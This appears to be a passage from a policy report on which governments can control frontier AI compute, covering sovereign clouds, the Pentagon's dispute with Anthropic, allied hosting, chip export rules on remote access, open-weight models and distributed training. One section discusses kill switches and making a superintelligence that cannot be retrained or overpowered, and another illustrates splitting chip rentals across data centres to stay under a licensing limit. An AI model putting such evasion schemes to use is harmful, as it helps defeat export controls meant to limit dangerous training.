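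Encryption also doesn't hide who used the service, when, or how much, and it can't keep the service running. If sanctions forced the provider to close an account, the customer would still have the encryption key but could no longer reach the data.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a service set up to keep foreign governments from reading its data or shutting it down. The French hearing covered three that use American technology.

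| Service | Who controls it | American company's role | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bleu** | Orange and Capgemini, both French | Microsoft supplies the technology but owns no shares | Updates and support from Microsoft |
| **S3NS** | Thales, a French defence company | Google supplies the technology and has a non-voting observer | Updates and support from Google |
| **AWS European Sovereign Cloud** | Amazon, with staff in the European Union | Amazon owns it | Orders to Amazon |

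French ownership gives the strongest legal protection, because an American judge doesn't have the same power over Thales as over an American company. Google itself can't obtain SecNumCloud, France's security certificate for sensitive data, because American courts can give it orders. S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that offers Google's cloud technology, obtained the certificate in December 2025 after five years of work.

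Bleu's technology still comes from abroad, and Microsoft has acknowledged that a break in American technology links would affect the service. It might run for some time without updates, but unrepaired security flaws would accumulate.

Amazon says its European service could keep operating if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That should help if a cable breaks, but it would help less if the US government gave Amazon an order, because the parent company could pass the order on to its European subsidiary. The subsidiary's European managers might refuse to comply, but nobody knows how such a conflict would end.

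A sovereign cloud could run Mistral's models or any open-weight model without an American developer's permission, but it could still lose access to a closed American model through an order like the one to Anthropic.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to let another country's law apply. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of it without Estonia's permission.

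Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the government published for comment in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. It proposes three arrangements:

- **Private hub**: a foreign government uses a data centre in Saudi Arabia under its own law.
- **Extended hub**: a company runs the data centre under the foreign country's law, by agreement with that country's government.
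- **Virtual hub**: a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts help to enforce that state's orders.

The foreign country would depend on Saudi Arabia to keep its promise, because Saudi Arabia would still control the electricity, cables and roads. If the operator were American, the US government could also give the operator orders, whatever Saudi Arabia had agreed with the foreign country.

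These arrangements could weaken safety oversight, because the host would give up some of its right to inspect and the foreign country's inspectors would be far away. Unless the agreement made someone responsible for inspections, a developer might face less scrutiny at such a site than elsewhere in either country.

### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space would still be subject to a country's law, even though it would have no host country. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. If the United States registered an orbiting data centre, American law would apply to it much as it does to a ship that flies the American flag.

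Only a "launching state" can register a space object. This is a state that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they decide together which one registers it. A developer might therefore look for a lenient government and launch from its territory. The developer's home state could still give it orders, and the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

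An orbital data centre would strengthen the home state's position, because no host government could send inspectors or seize the machines. Other countries could refuse to allow ground stations and radio links on their territory, but the data centre could send a model's answers to a station elsewhere, which would pass them to users over the ordinary internet.

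## Proposals for US allies to host frontier developers

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and politicians in Germany and Britain responded by inviting the company to move, but it stayed in San Francisco. A more modest proposal has lasted longer. American developers would put more of their computing in allied countries, which would give the hosts some bargaining power over access to AI. Supporters of this proposal mostly have middle powers in mind, countries such as Canada and Japan that have substantial wealth or influence but no frontier developer of their own.

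### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, which probably threatened more revenue than the loss of the Pentagon's own contract.

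Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its appeal brief. The company sued in two courts, with opposite results so far.

| Court | Law behind the designation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court in San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and struck it down in August |
| Appeals court in Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing | Three judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |

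Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

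The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or use it to extract data. She said the law's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. One designation stands for now, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

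Being based in Europe would not have given the company a legal right to refuse the military. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence, so, as Constantin points out, a European developer in the same position would have to rely on its contract.

### Invitations from Europe

Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission in March. He suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a new base for Anthropic, with money from European pension funds. He told DW that the plan would probably fail but that Europe needed to "think much bigger". London's mayor also invited the company, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*.

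The June cut-off prompted more proposals. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to consider bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls this unrealistic, partly because the company is more patriotic than its European admirers assume. Some commentators saw Canada as part of a safety-minded alliance that might attract Anthropic. But Prime Minister Mark Carney publicly argued for having several suppliers, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

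Anthropic expanded in London, Shehadi (2026) reported in April in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. The company already had about 200 employees in Britain, and AI News mentions a possible second stock market listing there. Neither the expansion nor a listing would take Anthropic outside American law.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

A developer that wanted to escape American control would have to move its chips, money, model weights and staff abroad. The president could block most of that under existing laws without asking Congress.

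| What the company needs | How Washington could stop it |
|---|---|
| Its existing chips | Moving them abroad counts as an export, so officials can require a licence and refuse it |
| New chips | Officials can threaten chipmakers' access to American equipment and software |
| Money | The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block foreign transactions after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad |
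| Weights and trade secrets | The same two laws, with prison for people who break them |
| Staff | Individuals can mostly leave, but they can't legally take the company's secrets |

A departure would be hard to keep secret, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to prepare for it. Foreign banks would also hesitate to help, since nearly all the large ones do business in the United States. If this argument is right, developers can't credibly threaten to leave when Congress considers regulating them.

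Even if the US government let Anthropic move to the EU, the company would be short of computing power there. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht (2026) compares the roughly one million Amazon chips due to come online for Anthropic at a single American project with the about 57,000 AI chips in the EU's entire public supercomputing network. The EU's planned "gigafactories", large publicly supported AI data centres, won't operate before 2028. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in New York and that moving would have forced it to start again on a smaller exchange.

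Critics argue that a government willing to let Nvidia sell chips to China would surely let a company move to Canada. But chip sales leave the profits and jobs in America, while a departing developer would take many of them away. Critics also argue that export law may not cover model weights. But the government never formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, and officials showed with the June order that they can impose a new restriction by letter.

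A company could also move its headquarters and keep renting American data centres. Washington could still cut off the company's remote access to them, a power the Commerce Department claimed over Chinese companies in November. A ruling against President Trump's tariffs limited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but tariffs are taxes, and the act was written to let presidents block transactions.

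A better objection is that developers could move gradually. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so over several years, where today's chips are matters less than where companies install their replacements. Staff can also leave gradually without provoking opposition. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, and the US government did not object.

A sudden move therefore looks close to impossible while the government opposes it, but a gradual shift of computing to allies is much easier. The Trump administration already promotes American data centres abroad, so Leicht wants allies to present hosting to Washington as a way of buying American. He thinks loud public invitations only force Anthropic to decline and help the administration portray it as disloyal.

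### Leicht's case for hosting

Leicht thinks the world would be better off if a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business were in allied democracies. He still regards the American AI project as the best realistic bet, but he worries that one country's politics could disrupt all of it. He also sees three benefits for a host country.

A host country could enforce contracts for access to AI models. Suppose an American developer builds a data centre in Canada and promises Canadian hospitals its newest model for ten years. In the fifth year, it sells the data centre's capacity to customers who pay more. A Canadian court could order the developer to either keep its promise or leave the machines idle. Leaving them idle would be expensive, so the developer would have a reason to keep its promise.

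Hosts could also jointly withhold inference capacity from the world market. Leicht compares them to oil exporters in OPEC, some of which have gained bargaining power from single-digit shares of world supply. He suggests that a coalition able to take 10% of the world's inference offline could cause serious harm elsewhere, even if it had mostly used that capacity itself.

Finally, a host could tax the developer's income. If AI replaces workers, governments will lose income tax and will need to collect more from the companies that supply the AI. There is good evidence that data centres can raise a lot of local tax. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* reports that Loudoun County in Virginia collects about ten dollars in tax from data centres for every dollar it spends on services for them. But that revenue comes from taxing buildings and equipment, and AI profits are harder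 to tax. A developer could pay its Canadian subsidiary a modest fee for running the machines and report most of the profit elsewhere. Leicht accepts that hosts would also have to offer large tax breaks.

Allies would also have to offer concessions such as government contracts, fast permits, and exemptions from copyright and data protection law that let developers train as freely as in America. Writers and residents in the host country would bear some of the burden, even if they never used the model.

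### What would a 10% cut do to prices?

The following illustration uses an invented figure for how customers respond to prices. Suppose demand for inference has a constant price elasticity of 0.5, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount people buy by about 0.5%. If 10% of capacity goes offline, the price has to rise until customers want only 90% of what they bought before. The new price is then:

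old price × 0.9^(−1/0.5) = old price × 0.9^(−2) ≈ old price × 1.23

So the price rises by about 23%. The result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity.

| Capacity offline | Price rise if elasticity is 0.25 | If elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 52% | 23% | 11% |

Real price rises would probably be smaller after the first few weeks, because developers could move chips from training to inference.

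The calculation also shows that operators outside the coalition would earn 23% more from the same machines. Much of that extra money would go to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The operators' customers would pay for it, including hospitals and small companies in countries that had no part in the dispute.

The comparison with oil is also weak in another way. An exporter that cuts production can sell the oil later and gets a higher price for what it still sells. Unused computing time cannot be sold later, and the chips keep losing value.

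### Would the threat work?

Taking 10% of the world's capacity offline would require a very broad coalition. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 18% of AI compute for training and inference combined is outside the United States and China, including the Gulf and Malaysia. Silicon Continent put Europe's share at 4.8% in 2025. If all of Europe switched off that same share of the world's inference capacity, the price in the illustration would rise by about 10%, and European users would lose their nearest supply.

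Ownership makes coordination harder still. Deloitte cites Oxford Internet Institute research showing that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI compute. A host country can order an American operator to shut down a site on its territory, but it can't make the site run Claude if the operator has locked the software from abroad. The host can therefore take capacity away from others without gaining a working model.

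In an essay on importing AI, Leicht distinguishes three ways a supplier can fail a customer country. Hosting a developer helps much more with some of these than with others.

| Risk | Example | How much hosting helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | The developer raises prices or stops offering its best version | A little, though being able to switch suppliers probably helps more |
| Squeezed supply | The developer moves scarce computing to other customers | A lot, because the host can hold reserved machines to a contract |
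| Cut-off | The US government forbids access | Not much, because the developer will probably obey its home state |

In June, a US government order exposed Anthropic to criminal penalties if it kept serving foreigners. Even the loss of a large foreign data centre would probably not have persuaded its managers to risk prison. Hosting could still make Washington hesitate before issuing such an order, but only if officials consider allies. Leicht (2026), *The Moonshot*, written days after the shutdown, concluded that officials hadn't seriously considered the effects on allies.

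Washington could also retaliate by refusing licences for new chips, raising tariffs, or reducing intelligence sharing, which would hurt European countries badly while Russia threatens them. A government that depends on American protection would struggle to convince anyone that it would shut down an American company's data centre in a dispute over access to an AI model. A fine, or a court order covering one building, is a more believable threat.

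No host government is publicly known to have used a data centre in this way. France and Britain both had American-run data centres on their soil when they lost Fable 5, and neither publicly threatened those sites. This leaves Leicht's hosting argument untested, but it is only weak evidence against it, since the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and the sites also served local businesses.

Leicht is sceptical of governments that build data centres and hope for customers. In an exchange with a reader, he argued that most middle powers would lose money competing with countries that have cheaper energy and fewer rules. His case for hosting applies to sites that frontier developers want to use. The EU's approach seems closer to what he warns against. According to Silicon Continent, the EU allocated 12 gigafactories to 12 different countries, some with very expensive power, because each member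 state wanted a share of the benefits.

### Can allied hosting check American promises?

Some supporters of hosting argue that it would improve safety even if the host made no threats. If the United States promised to limit a dangerous kind of training, an ally with the data centre on its soil could monitor the site's electricity use, inspect the operator's records and question its staff, which would make the promise harder to break in secret.

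This would work only for what happened at that site. An American developer could do the sensitive training in Texas and use the allied data centre for inference.

The United States might not agree to such monitoring. Critics say Australia gave up some sovereignty over Pine Gap, a joint American and Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs, in return for the benefits. The host of a data centre on similar terms could inspect little of it. To check a safety promise, an ally would need a written right of entry, trained inspectors, and a commitment from the developer to train the relevant models there.

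### A plan for middle powers if superintelligence arrives

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a more drastic plan, based on the assumption that an American or Chinese superintelligence could leave every other country economically and militarily helpless. In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much bargaining power as they can. They would host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in frontier developers, use AI widely and support American foreign policy. If Washington still denied them access, they would threaten to send chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.

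The plan also calls for kill switches that would let allies disable or destroy the machines in US data centres if the United States stopped sharing its AI. An American promise of access would be more believable because breaking it could mean losing those machines. But the United States would have to let foreigners cripple its most valuable infrastructure, and a spy or a hacker might trigger the switch during a false alarm. No American government is likely to accept this soon, and the plan presents it as a demand for much later.

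In the second stage, the developer builds its superintelligence to refuse to help America or China subjugate other states. This is far harder than adding a rule to a chatbot, because allies would have to know that nobody could retrain, replace or overpower the system. A truly binding refusal would also mean giving an AI permanent military and political power, so the plan suggests that the commitment might expire after two years.

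One critic objects that the main problem is aligning a superintelligence at all, and that it makes no sense to accept a higher risk of misalignment to give some countries a larger share of the future. According to the plan itself, having more powerful states could also cause wars and encourage reckless competition. In its favour, middle powers with some bargaining power could press the United States and China to slow down. The guaranteed access in the first stage would be useful even if superintelligence is not near. The second stage depends on controlling what a superintelligence does, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

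### Controlling something the AI industry needs

A country can also gain influence by controlling a product that AI developers can't easily get elsewhere. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and Japan and South Korea hold important positions in the semiconductor supply chain. In a June interview, Leicht told Reed (2026) that advanced manufacturing and the testing of new medicines could give countries similar influence. Someone would still have to test a drug designed by AI and build a factory to make it.

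This kind of influence has a legal advantage over hosting. The Dutch government can give ASML orders directly because it is ASML's home state, whereas a country that hosts an Amazon data centre has to compete with the United States for authority over Amazon. But this influence works slowly. Withholding a machine today reduces the supply of chips many months from now and doesn't affect chips already running in Virginia. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so American export law applies to them. And a country that withholds a product gives the United States a reason to build it at home.

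Another approach is to focus less on controlling frontier AI and more on using it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This approach depends on someone continuing to sell them the technology. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four options: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one AI superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. A country could combine most of these options with hosting a frontier developer.

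### Building an allied frontier model

Middle powers would have a home state's authority over a frontier model only if they hosted its developer. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that building an allied frontier developer would cost about $500 billion over four years. It would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Of that $500 billion, $275–300 billion would go to chips and data centres, and about $25 billion would go to buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

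He admits that his computing figures could be far off. The allied project would spend about $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the American companies also have to serve billions of customers, and a new developer could focus mostly on research and training in its first years.

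The likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties to the United States. Washington could also offer any member new data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money in advance, in a form they can't take back.

The project would be meant to escape dependence on the United States, but it would still depend on it at first. It would need American chips, and probably American coding agents, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Reed asked why the US government wouldn't stop the project, and Leicht agreed that the government would be very hostile to it. Officials who had just pulled Fable 5 from the market over its hacking abilities would be unlikely to want to supply chips for a European version they couldn't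 control.

Another frontier developer, based in an allied country, would give more governments a say in how a leading model is built and protect their citizens from suddenly losing access to American models. It would also add a competitor with strong reasons to hurry, so it would not automatically make AI safer.

Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, and that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the price. On that estimate, it would cost close to $600 billion if it started now. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an excuse for doing nothing, because Leicht dismisses anything less ambitious as self-deception. Most middle powers can realistically choose only among partial protections. Leicht's advice on imports includes secure domestic data centres for national security work, contracts with several suppliers,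 and a weaker allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

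## Chinese developers using foreign data centres, and models anyone can download

American law stops most sales of the best American chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. This was mostly legal until November 2026, because the rules restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them over the internet. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, and no government can take those back once they are released.

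### Who owned the chips and who rented them

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train the model and then take the results home.

The Journal traced a larger deal that November. Aivres, a server maker in California, sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for roughly $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for a customer in Shanghai, the start-up INF Tech. Nvidia couldn't have sold those chips to INF Tech in China, but INF Tech could use them legally because an Indonesian company owned them and they stayed in Indonesia.

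*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were among the customers. American banks, hedge funds and state pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

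That count doesn't measure how much training took place. ByteDance also needs chips to serve its users outside China, and a data centre with one small Chinese customer counts the same as one that a Chinese company fills.

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had treated cloud computing and the remote use of software as outside its regulations since 2009. A data centre could therefore rent a chip to a company that was not allowed to buy one. The main exception was for suppliers who knew the work would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

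Indonesia and Malaysia could have stopped these rentals on their own territory, but they had little reason to, since the data centres brought investment.

### The November 2026 rule

A BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, during a political scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips. A week earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent computing abroad before Washington tightened the rules.

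The rule still controls the chips rather than their use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and it can cover chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies.

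"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion Rule used for its caps. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which is very few compared with what frontier training uses. A developer with 760 H100s would need about 11 years to reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights.

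Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which BIS can threaten even though it can't easily switch off chips already installed abroad.

BIS also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to the Al Jazeera report *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Exporting advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so they can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, although the exporter has to report the sale.

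Nvidia quickly halted shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the halt as temporary but likely to slow data centre construction in the region.

Malaysia had full legal authority over data centres in the country, but it had trouble enforcing the new restrictions because it didn't have proper records of who had bought chips there. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a Malaysian minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the buyers' names.

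The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on sending closed model weights abroad. BIS could still restrict a particular American developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote use of a controlled chip, regardless of who owns it or when it was exported. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. Congress may now decide the issue through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

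| Measure | What it does about remote access | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote Access Security Act** | Lets BIS require licences for remote use itself | Passed by the House only |
| **BIS rule on remote access** | Requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent to Chinese companies above the limit | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| **Cloud Security Act** | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
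| **Defence bill** | Orders the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access | Text published; House vote possible within days |

The Cloud Security Act is by far the weakest of these because the companies that would report misuse earn money from the customers they would report. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) lists one Democrat and one Republican as the Act's sponsors.

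The defence bill would go further. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, on the bill's remote-access provision. He says the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the bill passes, a future administration couldn't drop the licence requirement as easily as the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, because it would need Congress to change the law.

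One gap is that Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres inside the United States. The November rule probably doesn't cover these rentals, because nobody exports the chips. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Treasury Secretary to close the gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026). He wrote that a data centre's location "should not determine whether safeguards on advanced American technology apply".

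For most of 2026, a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips from an American company in Virginia as well as from a Malaysian one in Johor. The United States had the strongest possible jurisdiction over the Virginia site, as host, home and supplier state, but it had no rule against the rental. Supporters of domestic control would rightly reply that the United States can at least see and stop such work whenever it decides to, but doing so requires a law as well as a domestic site.

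### Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after publication

A rented chip stays in one place and has an owner. Neither is true of published weights, as a recent Chinese model shows.

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

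The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. This is probably because breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well.

On 4 November Moonshot published the weights. The powers that governments had over the model changed completely that day.

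| Stage | What China could order | What other governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Before and during training** | Moonshot leaves out dangerous material, runs tests or stops | Refuse to supply chips, or stop a training run on their territory |
| **23 October to 4 November** | Moonshot withdraws the model or keeps the weights private | Block Moonshot's service at home |
| **After 4 November** | Moonshot takes down its own copy and changes its next model | Ban use at home and order local websites to remove the files |

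There is no public sign that the Chinese government asked for the removal or tried to delay publication. It had the power to do both, since Moonshot's offices and staff are in China and chatbots there need official approval before public release.

After publication, even all the world's governments together could not be sure of recalling the model. They could remove it from the main download sites and ban cloud companies from running it, but a criminal group with a copy on its own disk would ignore them. In June, by contrast, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within hours of receiving a single letter.

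Moonshot's decisions before training therefore matter more than anything a regulator could do later. Anyone with Fable 5's weights could have run the model without its classifiers, whereas leaving material out of the training data changes the weights themselves.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of protection lasts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of small language models. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with other safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A hacker could likewise give Kimi a manual, and Kimi's score of 81% suggests that it wouldn't need much help.

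Access to chips still limits what people can do with a published model. Anyone can store a copy, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, whose operator can refuse the customer. Controls on chips therefore do more against large-scale misuse than against a small group that needs only one copy.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is relevant because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Both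 estimates are around a year old and average over many abilities, so the gap for any one dangerous skill could be quite different.

Suppose open-weight models are six months behind private ones. In January, an American company finishes a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software, and keeps the weights private. The government arranges for software makers to use the model first, and they publish repairs by March. In July, an open-weight model can find the same flaws. A hospital that installed the repairs in spring is safe from attacks that use those flaws, while one that takes a year to update its systems is exposed from July until it finishes.

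The delay therefore helps a government a good deal if it uses the time to make repairs, but very little if it only keeps the model from others. Foreign hospitals benefit only if the repairs reach them too, and the June order cut foreign defenders off from Mythos 5.

There may also be no delay for a particular ability. In Anthropic's own tests, an earlier Kimi model could already reproduce the most serious result behind the June shutdown.

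The delay could grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, whether for commercial reasons or because their government told them to. It could shrink if they trained on more answers from American models. If AI progress speeds up, a six-month delay will mean a larger gap in ability than it does now.

### Training over many distant sites

Controls on large data centres are based on the assumption that frontier training has to happen in a few of them. That would no longer be true if a developer could spread the training over dozens of ordinary sites.

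Communication is the main obstacle. In normal training, each group of chips works on a different batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. All the groups combine their results before the next step, which may come a few seconds later. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so chips linked this way would spend nearly all their time waiting.

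Douillard and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, found a way to communicate much less, which they describe in *DiLoCo*:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its own copy for about 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their weights, average the changes and update the shared model.
4. They repeat the process from the new copy.

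With eight groups of chips, this method worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If each step takes ten seconds, a site with the slow connection above would train for 83 minutes before each exchange of about 19 minutes. Later methods also compress the data that sites send. However, the models in the DiLoCo experiments were small, and keeping the copies from drifting apart is harder with more sites.

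*Covenant-72B* (2026), a technical report from March, describes what was then the largest training run of this kind over the ordinary internet. Its participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

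Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the computation set as the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. The newest frontier models have probably used even more.

The gap is closing, however. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet training would close the 1,000-fold gap in about five years. The rates may well not hold, because small projects grow quickly at first and later ones would need far more chips than volunteers can offer.

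A company or a government with plenty of chips could get there sooner. It could also stay under the low limit in the November rule by spreading the work across data centres. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s in each of 20 data centres with different owners. Each data centre is below the limit, but together they provide 14,000 chips, which could do 10^26 operations in about seven months if spreading the work didn't reduce efficiency. BIS anticipated part of this. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts the combined computing of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. But the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and each owner would see only a customer renting 700 chips.

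Frontier developers spread training differently. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model, announced in December 2023, across several of its own data centres linked by fast private connections. A government can find sites this large, so the method doesn't hide the training, but an inspector has to visit several places instead of one and may have to deal with several governments.

### Controls on manufacture and very large sites

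A training run needs about the same number of chips whether they are in one building or fifty, though spreading them out usually takes a few more because some of the work is less efficient. Controls on making chips therefore still limit developers, because chips from TSMC and chipmaking machines from ASML, unlike models, can't be downloaded.

American lawmakers want to tighten this control. The MATCH Act, part of the defence bill, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026), the act would give partner countries 150 days to bring their rules into line, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Another part of the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require tracking for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia has already said it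 will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips.

Control over chip manufacture is incomplete, since smugglers bring chips into China and Chinese companies make their own. It is also slow to take effect, because chips already in data centres keep working for years. But it has limited China to about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which no control on model weights could have done.

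Very large training sites also remain hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power, a grid connection and a lot of cooling, so the host country's government can find it and send in inspectors. This stays useful for as long as frontier training needs that many chips. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so it will later be possible to train an equally capable model at a site too small to attract attention.

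The US controls that still work are also the crudest. Restricting chips slows careful and careless Chinese developers equally, and it gives the US government no say over what they remove from their training data. Moonshot decided what to remove for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only the Chinese government could have ordered it to remove more.

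## People harmed by AI built or run in another country

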